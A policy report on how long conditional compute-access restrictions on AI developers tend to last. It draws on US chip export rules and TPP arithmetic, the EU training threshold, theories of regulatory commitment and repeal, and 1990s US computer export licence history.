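# The durability of conditional compute-access restrictions on AI developers

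## What the restrictions are and what it means for one to last

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. A conditional compute-access restriction lets a developer obtain or use compute, or train or release a model above a set size, only if the developer meets stated conditions. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and the European Union attaches duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The durability of a restriction is how long it keeps its legal force, strictness and enforcement after the politics that produced it have changed. Durability is separate from merit, since a bad rule can last for decades and a government may have good reason to drop a rule that once made sense.

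### Why governments can control compute

AI models depend on data, algorithms and compute, and compute is the easiest of them to regulate. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, call it detectable, excludable and quantifiable. Training a leading model is hard to hide because it takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power. A seller can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm once its inventor has published it. Officials can also count chips and measure what each one does. A handful of companies, often just one, dominate steps in the supply chain such as chip design and the making of fabrication equipment, so a government with legal power over those companies can reach developers far outside its own territory.

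The same paper also gives reasons to doubt that a limit will stay effective. Better algorithms and hardware keep lowering the compute that any given capability requires, so a limit can become less effective even if its wording stays the same. AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. The paper responds that the most capable models will still come from a few very large users of compute, as long as more compute keeps producing more capability. That seems right for the most capable models, but it doesn't address small models with a dangerous speciality. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds the practical worry that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves, and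 none has an independent technical means of checking them.

### FLOP and TPP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute thresholds for training are set in total FLOP over the whole training run. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which datasheets shorten to FLOPS. The two are easy to confuse, and *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes the European threshold of 10²⁵ as operations per second, when it is a total.

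US export rules measure chips by total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, set out the formula in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations, so in practice one can multiply the datasheet figure by the bit length. A chip can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length offsets that difference. The calculation for the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia, is as follows.

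1. NVIDIA's product page lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for the SXM version of the chip, working with 8-bit numbers.
2. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. A footnote in an early datasheet from NVIDIA (2024) halves the figure without it. BIS counts only the figure without sparsity: 3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979.
3. Multiply by the bit length: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.
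4. Repeat for the other bit lengths and keep the highest result. At 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 is again 15,832. At 64 bits, 67 × 64 is only 4,288.

The H100 therefore has a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 at which the 2023 rule applies to a chip on TPP alone. The rule can also cover chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, exporters add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, so a thousand H100s come to about 15.8 million.

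At its peak 16-bit speed, a single H100 would need about 320 years to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand of them would need about twelve days. Real runs take longer because no cluster sustains its peak speed. Training at this scale takes so many chips that rules about chips and rules about large models tend to affect the same few companies.

### The forms a condition takes

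The oldest form is the export licence, a government permit for a particular transaction. The exporter names the goods and the buyer, and may not ship until officials agree. Their decision depends heavily on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant shows an exceptional reason. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its facts, with no presumption either way. Under a presumption of approval, they favour granting the licence.

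The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) gives exporters case-by-case review for some chips bound for China if they accept certain conditions. They must certify that the sale will not delay any US customer's order, and that shipments to China and Macau will stay at or below half of what US customers have received. The recipient must screen whoever uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment. Some of these terms guard against misuse and others protect American buyers, so different groups have reasons to defend different parts of the rule.

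A government can also set conditions on what a data centre does after its chips arrive. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS published in January 2025, a cloud company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in many countries. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that, in exchange, the company had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries. According to the National Law Review, the November 2026 rule on remote access goes further by requiring a licence when a data centre gives companies from China and other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP.

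Know-your-customer (KYC) duties, which come from banking, require a chip seller or cloud provider to establish who its customers are and who owns them, and in some versions what they plan to use the computing for. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed such a duty on US cloud providers with foreign customers. Ansari considers KYC simple enough for one provider to apply but hard to apply across many, because a customer that one company turns away can split its work among several others.

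Some duties begin above a training threshold. In the European Union, the developer of a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Biden's order required developers to report to the government on models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Unlike a licence, these duties don't require the developer to get approval before going ahead, so a regulator who objects has to act afterwards.

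Approval before release is the last restriction to apply in a model's life. After the developer finishes training, a public body must examine the model before customers may have it. This report treats how that worked in 2026 as part of the record of conditions on developers.

All of these restrictions differ from a ban because the developer can do something to gain access. In practice, though, a condition that nobody tries to meet is close to a ban. When BIS moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in 2026, it expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a real chance of approval.

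Other commitments are voluntary pledges. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and a developer that withdrew would break no statute. A pledge can last, but only as long as the company chooses to keep it, and a change of mind in government can also end it.

### Three levels of durability

A restriction has legal force while its text binds people. It is stricter when it covers more actors and demands more of them. It is enforced when officials check compliance and punish breaches. These properties can vary separately, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS published the rule on 13 January 2025, with compliance due on 15 May. Before its main duties took effect, the bureau's new head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement staff not to enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance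 Guidance*. The formal repeal came only in November 2026, 22 months after publication. By then, BIS had acknowledged that the rule was never enforced, The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports. How long the rule lasted therefore depends on whether a researcher measures legal force or enforcement.

Biden's executive order went the plain way. It took effect in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

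A restriction's strictness is harder to judge from its text, partly because its effect can change while the wording stays the same. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) counted three or four models above Europe's 10²⁵ threshold. The compute used for notable models was then doubling about every six months, so the same threshold would cover more developers each year without being amended. Export controls can instead become looser in effect, as sellers design chips that fall just under the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) widened its chip controls in October 2023 partly to "close loopholes" and so that they would "remain durable", in a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). On that view, a rule has to be amended to keep the same effect. Kessler defended a loosening on similar grounds in a BIS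 statement (2026), saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". An amendment by itself is therefore weak evidence that a rule has become stricter or looser. That depends on how much of the rule's original target it still reaches.

### How a rule weakens without repeal

Raising a threshold is the most visible way to weaken a restriction. The January 2026 rule kept the 4,800 threshold, so the H100 still needs a licence for China. But it added a second threshold at 21,000, below which exporters who accept the conditions no longer face a presumption of denial. The H100 falls between the two. A higher threshold does not always weaken a rule, though. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically, which would release some developers but perhaps return the law to the handful of frontier models it originally covered.

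Exemptions let certain buyers or uses through without changing the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. BIS included this exemption from the start, so it was part of the rule's original scope, but adding or widening such an exemption later under pressure would be a retreat.

A delay can do as much damage to a rule as an exemption, because the people it targets can use the time to prepare. When companies asked for longer notice of its 2022 controls, BIS replied that six more months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. Delay also gives opponents another chance to fight the rule before anyone has spent money on complying with it. A new president took office during the four months before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, and the government then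 did not enforce it.

Under self-certification, the condition stays in force, but the regulated company certifies its own compliance. The January 2026 rule combines self-certification with outside testing. An independent laboratory checks what the chips can do, the exporter certifies the state of US supply, and BIS promises to confirm the relevant claims by whatever methods it considers appropriate. How strictly BIS checks them depends on how many staff it assigns.

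Finally, a government can accept payment in place of a security condition. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The policy also included security conditions, so the fee did not replace them, but it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

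### Effective coverage: an invented example

Effective coverage is the share of the originally targeted activity that a rule still governs in practice, after exemptions and failures of enforcement. Suppose a country requires a licence for every advanced chip that leaves its ports, and 100,000 such chips leave each year. (The country and all the figures are invented.) Five years later not a word of the main text has changed. But ministers have exempted 40% of the chips, and inspectors have the staff to reach only half of the rest:

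100,000 × (1 − 0.40) × 0.50 = 30,000

The rule is still fully in force, but its effective coverage is 30%. Full enforcement would raise coverage to 60% even with the exemptions in place, while ending the exemptions at the same inspection rate would raise it to 50%.

The example assumes that exporters comply only when they are checked, which is too pessimistic. If half of the unchecked exporters complied anyway, coverage would be 45%. The example also treats all chips alike. If the exempt chips were the most powerful, the rule would govern less than 30% of the computing power, and that share is what matters for most purposes.

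### Where political will changes, and what counts as evidence

Elections are the obvious source of change. Trade bargaining is another, because a government can quickly offer chip licences in talks about tariffs or other matters. US law lets BIS loosen or tighten export rules without prior notice or public comment, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day it was published. Lobbying works more slowly, often through elected officials. In a comment to BIS on the 2022 controls, for example, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that foreign producers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. A crisis such as an accident or attack involving AI would probably bring demands for stricter conditions, while a war or a recession might persuade ministers to relax or drop the existing ones.

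Several kinds of evidence bear on durability, but none covers all of it. Political theory can explain why a government would keep a costly rule, but not how often governments do. Older licensing regimes, for computers or nuclear materials, have run long enough to show how rules end, but their technologies and politics were different. The record of AI rules is the most direct evidence, but it covers barely four years, and much of it is the work of one American agency. Enforcement data and technical models help show how much a rule covers in practice, which is hard to see from the legal text. Statistics on policy survival give a base rate if the policies sampled are similar to these, and surveys can show whether voters would notice or mind if a rule disappeared. Legal and technical designs for making rules last are mostly untried on AI, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experience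 in other fields.

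## Theories of why governments keep or drop costly conditions

Conditions on compute burden the government that imposes them every year, through lost chip sales, slower investment or friction with trading partners. Whether the government keeps the conditions depends on how much it values them, how large the burden is and how hard they would be to remove. Most theories of durability explain why one of these factors rises or falls, so this section begins with a small model that contains all three.

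### A toy model of repeal

Suppose a government repeals a rule in the first year that the rule's cost exceeds its benefit by more than the cost of repeal. All the numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary. The benefit is 10 every year. The cost is 6 + 2t in year t, because the regulated industry grows and gives up more business each year. Repealing an executive order costs 1, since a president can revoke it with a signature. Repealing a statute costs 6, since it takes a majority in the legislature and time that members wanted for other bills.

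| Year | Cost | Cost minus benefit | Executive order (repeal cost 1) | Statute (repeal cost 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | stays | stays |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | stays | stays |
| 3 | 12 | 2 | falls | stays |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | | stays |
| 5 | 16 | 6 | | stays |
| 6 | 18 | 8 | | falls |

Suppose an accident involving AI raises the benefit to 16 in year 6. The gap shrinks to 18 − 16 = 2, and the government keeps the statute. If the benefit stays at 16, the statute lasts until year 9. If people forget the accident and the benefit returns to 10, the government drops the statute in year 7. The accident makes no difference to the executive order, which the government dropped three years earlier.

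An election can have the opposite effect. If a new government takes office in year 3 and values the rule at 4 instead of 10, the gap is 12 − 4 = 8, which is large enough that it repeals even the statute at once. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI fifteen months after it took effect, which looks more like this kind of change in government than a slow rise in cost.

How fast the cost grows can matter as much as the legal form. If the cost rose by 1 a year instead of 2, the executive order would last until year 6, as the statute does in the table, and the statute would last until year 11.

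### Why a government breaks a promise it still believes in

A government may also drop a condition without any change in its aims. Kydland and Prescott (1977) proved this in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, even assuming that everyone agrees on a fixed social goal and that policymakers know what their actions will do. The only complication is that people base their decisions today partly on what they expect the government to do later.

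The simplest example in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there, and nobody would if people were sure the government would never pay for dams and levees. But once the houses are standing, protecting them is the best choice left. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees. Each decision makes sense at the time, but the result is worse than if nobody had built there.

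The proof takes two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what people do, and S the social goal, which depends on all four. People's first decision depends on both policies, x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), because they anticipate the second one. Their second decision is x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A policymaker who waits until period 2 and then does what is best chooses π₂ so that

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

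The policy that would have been best from the start satisfies a longer condition:

(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ + (∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The extra term is the effect that the expected second policy had on people's first decision. By period 2 people have already made that decision, so the policymaker has no reason to count the effect. The two conditions agree only if expectations had no effect on x₁, or if changing x₁ makes no difference to the goal. In Kydland and Prescott's account, the failure arises even though the policymaker considers the whole future, because nothing makes later policymakers take account of how expectations of their choices shaped earlier behaviour. The committee for the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, which the two men shared, called this the key insight of their article.

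A compute condition can fail in the same way. Suppose a government promises chips only to data centres that meet a security standard. A developer that expects a waiver builds a cheaper site that doesn't meet the standard. Once the site has customers, granting the waiver may be the best choice left, even for officials who still believe in the standard. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that people can partly predict how policy will respond to circumstances, so the developer doesn't need to be certain of the waiver. The problem is smaller if the developer can upgrade the site cheaply later, because then the government loses little by insisting on the standard.

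### What made promises to utilities credible

Governments keep some costly promises. Patent systems survive even though, as Kydland and Prescott point out, society would gain in the short run by cancelling a patent once the invention exists. Economists who studied privatised utilities asked why governments keep some of these promises and break others.

Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain why a government might break a promise to let a utility recover its investment. Once an electricity company has buried cables that are worth little anywhere else, it will keep operating as long as its revenue covers its running costs, even if it never earns back what it spent on the cables. Its customers are also most of the voters, so a government can win votes by holding prices down without losing the electricity supply. Investors foresee this and either stay away or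 put money only into projects that pay back quickly. Breaking the promise is most tempting when the government needs little further investment, when courts and procedures do little to stop it, and when an election is near.

One example is Azurix, a company that paid almost $440 million in 1999 for a water concession in the province of Buenos Aires. According to the company, the provincial government then went back on commitments about tariffs and public works. Azurix gave up the concession after about two years and sought international arbitration.

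Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telecommunications in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that many different regulatory procedures could work, as long as something kept officials from acting arbitrarily. Without that restraint, long-term investment did not happen. In some countries, only an inflexible commitment was believable.

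A party with a majority in the British Parliament can change almost any law, which makes it hard to explain why companies would trust the government's regulatory commitments. *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector* (Spiller and Vogelsang, 1994) explains this partly by British Telecom's licence, which contained the pricing rules. British courts have a strong tradition of upholding contracts, and the government had to go through several agencies to amend the licence against the company's will. Investment rose sharply after privatisation, but the Conservatives also kept winning elections in those years, which may have reassured investors just as much. Spiller and Vogelsang expect the arrangement to hold only if changes of government are not long-term. Their paper predates the most important test for this report, a lasting change of government, which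 came only when Labour won the 1997 election.

*Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications* describes a tension in any system of utility regulation between committing to stable rules and responding to new circumstances. The tension is worse for compute because a limit on chip performance needs amending as chips change, while a telephone price formula can stay useful for years. A government that can amend the limit to keep it strict can also loosen it.

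A bigger difference between utilities and compute is who wants the government to keep its promise. The telephone company did and could sue if the government broke it, but a chip exporter or AI developer is usually glad when a government drops a restriction. The losers are the public, which has no contract to enforce, and companies that spent money on complying while their rivals waited. The lessons from utilities therefore apply more directly to promises of access for developers that comply than to promises to refuse access to those that don't.

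### The revocation problem

A condition has force because the government can refuse compute to a developer that breaches it, but refusing gets harder as the developer becomes more important. Suppose letting a breach pass would do 10 units of harm. While the developer's models are a novelty, cutting off its compute would do the country only 2 units of harm, so the threat is believable. Five years later, the same company runs software for hospitals, banks and the air force, and cutting it off would do 30. The government would now rather tolerate the breach. Because the developer knows this, it can treat the condition as optional.

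A condition becomes harder to enforce as more customers rely on the developer's product. The developer doesn't have to plan this, because ordinary commercial success is enough. If the armed forces use the product, the officials who enforce the condition also have to overrule colleagues in the defence ministry who rely on it. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett (2026) expects the most visible drawbacks of restraint to grow as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. He adds that investors are already building data centres on the assumption that progress will continue.

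The government can also threaten a smaller penalty. If it withholds only the developer's next shipment of chips, losing 6 units itself, the threat is believable again, because 6 is less than the 10 units of harm. Peter Barnett's preferred regime follows similar reasoning. It would restrict the training of new models but let people keep using existing ones, so they would give up less. A government can also cut off a developer more easily if the developer's customers can switch to a competitor. A developer that depends on public contracts, in turn, has a lot to lose from a fight. When the government and the developer depend on each other, they will probably negotiate a compromise that keeps the condition formally in place but gives the developer more time or a narrower duty.

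### Organised losers and scattered winners

The toy model treats the government as a single actor weighing costs and benefits. In practice, the people who bear the costs and the people who benefit lobby with very different intensity. *The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) explains why. Suppose a rule costs ten companies $100 million a year each and is worth $20 a year to each of 100 million residents (these figures are also invented). The country is better off with the rule, because residents gain $2 billion a year and the companies lose $1 billion. But each company has good reason to spend millions on lobbying, while no resident would give up an afternoon for $20 that they would get whether or not they helped. Olson concluded that large groups rarely organise unless someone compels their members or offers them a private reward for joining.

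Wilson (1980), in *The Politics of Regulation*, distinguished four kinds of politics by how widely costs and benefits are spread. DeLong (1982) summarises them in *Models of Regulation*. Politics is majoritarian when costs and benefits are both widespread, and interest-group when both fall on small groups. In client politics, a small group benefits and everyone bears the costs, as with many subsidies. When a small group bears the costs and everyone benefits, Wilson calls the politics entrepreneurial, because somebody has to rouse a public that would otherwise ignore the issue.

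Safety duties on a few large AI developers belong mostly in the entrepreneurial group, and on Olson's reasoning they should be fragile. The January 2026 chip rule is mixed. Its requirement that exports not delay US customers' orders benefits a small set of American buyers, who can be expected to notice if BIS stops enforcing it. Conditions that protect the general public have no such group to defend them, so a government under pressure might keep a rule's commercial conditions and let its security conditions lapse.

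DeLong reports an objection to Wilson's scheme from the legal scholar Peter Schuck, who asked what happens when nobody knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. That fairly describes AI. A company that expects to be a leading developer in five years may support a licensing rule it would fight if it expected to be a small competitor.

In Marver Bernstein's 1955 account, retold in Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* (1998), most regulatory laws come out of short bursts of public anger. The public then loses interest, politicians follow, and the agency is left alone with the companies it regulates. It becomes passive and eventually gives in to them.

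American environmental law is the main evidence against the theory that rules weaken when their benefits are scattered and their costs concentrated. Clean air is a textbook case, but Melnick cites a range of studies showing that the Environmental Protection Agency stayed adversarial and that its rules grew stricter over time. Environmental groups survived on small donations from people who believed in the cause. They also learned to threaten politicians with the anger of voters who weren't paying attention yet, for instance by publishing a list of the legislators with the worst records. Some companies sided with them out of self-interest. Eastern coal producers, whose coal was dirty, supported a 1977 requirement for cleaning equipment because it reduced the advantage of cleaner western coal.

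The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that profit from the same rule "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that gain when the law closes bars on Sundays. Compute conditions could attract similar allies, such as large developers that can afford compliance more easily than their smaller rivals. Melnick warns against relying on them, because the bootleggers are usually the junior partners and can't keep a policy going for long after the Baptists lose influence. It therefore matters for compute conditions whether public concern about AI outlasts the events that caused it.

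### Building an agency to outlast its founders

The political scientist Terry Moe argued in the 1980s that people who win a regulatory law know their opponents will hold power one day, and design the agency to withstand it. They put detailed duties into the statute, fix officials' terms and limit what a later president can order, even if this makes the agency work less well. In Moe's account, their opponents also influence the design, and bargain for slow procedures and many chances to appeal, which can make the agency fail.

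Spiller and Tommasi credit Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast as the first to link political structure to regulatory process in the United States. In their account, if an agency must announce a change, gather comments and give reasons that a court can review, the groups that won the original law get a warning and time to object. Spiller and Vogelsang see British White Papers as serving much the same purpose, since they announce policy changes and slow them down. US chip controls have little of this protection because BIS can change them without notice or comment. A supporter may learn that officials have loosened a rule on the day the change takes effect.

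Melnick describes how environmental reformers, who had read Bernstein, deliberately wrote strict deadlines into the statutes and gave citizens the right to sue. He thinks this worked partly because of wider changes in American politics, including more active courts and a more hostile press. The same clauses might have done less in another decade.

A law that is hard to weaken is usually hard to strengthen as well. Melnick notes that nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, but none passed until 1990. An emissions rule still does roughly the same job after ten years of deadlock. A compute threshold would remain in law but become less effective, because better algorithms would let developers do dangerous training with less compute than the threshold covers.

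### When a rule gains its own defenders

A rule can also become harder to remove because of what people do after it takes effect. The political scientist Paul Pierson called this policy feedback. A programme gives some groups money or a position to defend, and it shapes what the public expects from government. Pensioners, for example, became a strong lobby for public pensions largely because the pensions existed.

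Eric Patashnik applied the idea to reforms that benefit the general public in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). He found that passing the law was often the easier part. The US tax reform of 1986 removed many special exemptions, but Congress remained free to grant new ones and did so. Airline deregulation lasted because Congress closed the agency that had set fares, and because airlines reorganised their routes and fleets around competition. Going back would then have been expensive for companies that had once opposed the change.

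The toy model can include this by letting the cost of repeal grow. Suppose the executive order's repeal cost is 1 + t instead of 1, because each year more companies train compliance staff and sign contracts that assume the rule. The rule's cost minus its benefit is 2t − 4, which first exceeds 1 + t in year 6, so the order now lasts as long as the statute did. If the repeal cost rose by 2 a year, it would keep pace with the rule's growing cost, and the government would never repeal the order.

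Compute conditions give some companies a reason to defend them. The January 2026 rule creates work for independent testing laboratories, and a cloud company that has paid to secure its data centres may not want rivals to avoid the expense. But companies won't invest in complying with a rule they expect to disappear, so this support depends on early enforcement. The AI Diffusion Rule was never enforced, and companies had little reason to base their plans on it.

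Feedback can also make a rule harder to keep. Chip controls reduce American companies' sales and encourage Chinese firms to buy from domestic suppliers. As those suppliers improve, exporters can argue that the controls cost more and achieve less, and this argument gets stronger the longer the controls last. Theory alone can't establish which kind of feedback is stronger, because that depends on how fast substitutes develop compared with how fast the compliance industry grows.

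### Restraint that becomes impossible, or permanent

Two writers have drawn opposite warnings from these forces. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fears that governments will lose the ability to restrain AI. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause in AI development, once begun, might never end.

Peter Barnett considers an international ban on training runs above a compute threshold, with monitoring of the data centres that hold AI chips. This regime would be stricter than a licence condition. He lists fifteen ways it could become infeasible, five of them political, and rates how reversible each is.

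| Political pathway | How it blocks restraint | Peter Barnett's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence and public support | Voters and industries rely on AI and oppose limits | Difficult to reverse |
| AI company influence | Companies lobby and may use their own models to sway opinion | Reversible |
| States refuse verification | Rivals won't admit inspectors, above all to military sites | Reversible |
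| Weak deterrence and enforcement | Leaders won't punish violations | Reversible |
| Geopolitical change | Development spreads to more countries, or the US and China go to war | Difficult to reverse |

He gives none of the political pathways his most severe rating, "almost impossible", which he reserves for matters such as algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model. That seems right as far as it goes, since a government can change its mind, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. His precedent for verification is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

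Some of the ratings look optimistic, however. In his own table, company influence and social dependence each make the other worse, so the influence may be hard to reverse while the dependence remains. On enforcement, he reasons that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish violators. Kydland and Prescott's work gives reason to doubt this, because a leader can sincerely want a rule and still find, when a violation comes, that letting it go is the better option. The ratings are his judgements, and he offers no data on how often governments have recovered from comparable situations. He recommends acting early because, he says, nobody can identify the point of no return in advance.

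Matthew Barnett put the chance of laws that delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. He thought legislators could pass a ban meant to be permanent. They could also extend a temporary one, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month halt for some nuclear plants became part of a complete exit from nuclear power. Or regulators could set standards so strict that almost nobody meets them, which is how he explained the flat capacity of American nuclear power since 1990.

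He thinks two features of AI make an extension more likely. Nobody knows how to prove that an advanced system is safe, so a pause that ends only with proof may never end. Chips and algorithms also keep improving during a pause, so lifting it would cause a sudden jump in capability, which becomes more frightening the longer governments wait. In the toy model, this means the cost of repeal rises every year.

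Wilson's work, which is not about AI, offers some support for this. He thought agencies were driven more by fear of scandal than by desire for power, and that they add rules to protect themselves. In DeLong's summary, officials at the Food and Drug Administration see approving a harmful drug as a catastrophe, but don't give the same weight to patients who die waiting for a good one. An official who licenses large training runs would face the same lopsided incentives, and might keep a condition long after it had stopped being useful.

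Matthew Barnett's historical cases are less convincing. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among those that became permanent law, because a treaty followed in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 and the United States soon followed, so the moratorium had collapsed before the treaty. Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002 and had postponed the closures only in 2010. Its three-month halt revived an old policy with wide support, so it is weak evidence that temporary measures become permanent by themselves. Barnett also lists moratoriums that ended quickly, including the 1974 pause on some genetic engineering. His examples show that both outcomes are possible, but they give no basis for a figure between 10% and 50%.

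His argument also contains a strong reason to expect the reverse. He compares AI to tax havens, which survive because any country that refuses to follow the others gets rich, and he doubts that a long pause could last without something close to a world government. If so, most pauses would fail early, and the permanent ones he fears would be rare. His objection is to an open-ended halt, and he was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems and to compulsory liability insurance, both of which are closer to the conditions governments have tried.

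The two arguments conflict less when the timing of a limit is considered. People fight much harder to keep a product they already use than to get one they have never had. A limit imposed after AI has become part of daily life takes something away from millions of voters, and the pressures that Peter Barnett describes should weaken it. A limit on models that don't exist yet has few visible victims, so it is easier to sustain, but few people would complain if it turned out to be a mistake. Peter Barnett's plan to restrict new training while leaving existing models alone would therefore be more durable, but would run more of the risk that worries Matthew Barnett. A review date would reduce that risk but give opponents a fixed occasion to end the rule.

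The size of either risk depends on rates that can't be derived from theory. The toy model gives exact years only because its numbers are invented, and changing the growth of the cost from 2 to 1 moved the statute's end from year 6 to year 11. Nobody has measured that growth for a real compute condition. Theory does support some comparisons, for example that, other things being equal, a statute should outlast an executive order and a condition with organised beneficiaries should outlast one without them. But we can't tell from theory whether the difference is two years or twenty, or which mechanism will dominate when several pull in different directions. Bernstein's account of decay fitted the older American commissions well but failed for environmental law, and a reader in 1970 couldn't have predicted from the theory alone whether the new agencies would decay too.

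## Case histories: US export licences for computers and encryption in the 1990s

Two US export restrictions from the 1990s provide evidence of how quickly conditions wear out, which theory leaves open. American companies needed a licence to sell fast computers to China or Russia. For a few years, they could export stronger encryption only if they promised to give the authorities a way to read the encrypted data. By early 2002, the government had dropped the encryption condition and raised the speed threshold for computer licences nearly a thousandfold. These restrictions are the closest precedents for today's AI chip licences because the same US department administers them and the computer rule was also based on a measure of processing power.

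### A speed limit for computers

The computer rule was based on speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's study for Congress, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), the licensing threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1992 and 1,500 in 1994. In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers by the risk it saw in each. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. Tier 2 had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Exporters could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea.

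The arguments were mostly about tier 3, a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. It had one limit for civilian buyers and a lower one for military buyers, until the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) merged the two. (The bureau is now BIS.)

| Increase announced | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3 military limit (MTOPS) |
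|---|---|---|
| In force from January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over those six years the civilian limit rose 27-fold and the military limit 95-fold. From the 195 MTOPS of 1992, the increase is 974-fold. The civilian limit doubled every 15 months on average, but it stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years and then doubled about every six months.

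### Three causes of the increase

The limit rose largely because ordinary computers were getting faster. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that the fastest mass-market processor ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in August 2000. Officials expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit just above that, at 28,000. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so if the limit had stayed at 7,000, companies would have needed licences to export many of them.

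Buyers could also link cheap machines into a cluster. By 1999, engineers had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, and a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, was running its own cluster. GAO concluded that licensing individual machines was ineffective because a country could freely import slower computers and connect them.

Faster chips account for less of the final increase. The administration justified 190,000 MTOPS by pointing to new servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, or about 5,900 MTOPS per processor. The eight-processor machine of 2000 had 3,250 per processor, so faster chips raised the figure by a factor of only 1.8. The other factor of four came from changing the standard from an eight-processor machine to a 32-processor one. A limit just above eight-processor machines would have been roughly 50,000 MTOPS.

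Industry lobbying helps explain that choice. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) traced the increase to a letter from the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports, an industry group. Defense Department officials recalled industry representatives telling them that such servers would flood the market in early 2002, that China was the important long-term market, and that foreign competitors would capture it if the limit stayed. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report to Congress and found that only one, Unisys, was making such servers. Commerce had not studied foreign supply itself, and senior officials said they lacked the resources to do so.

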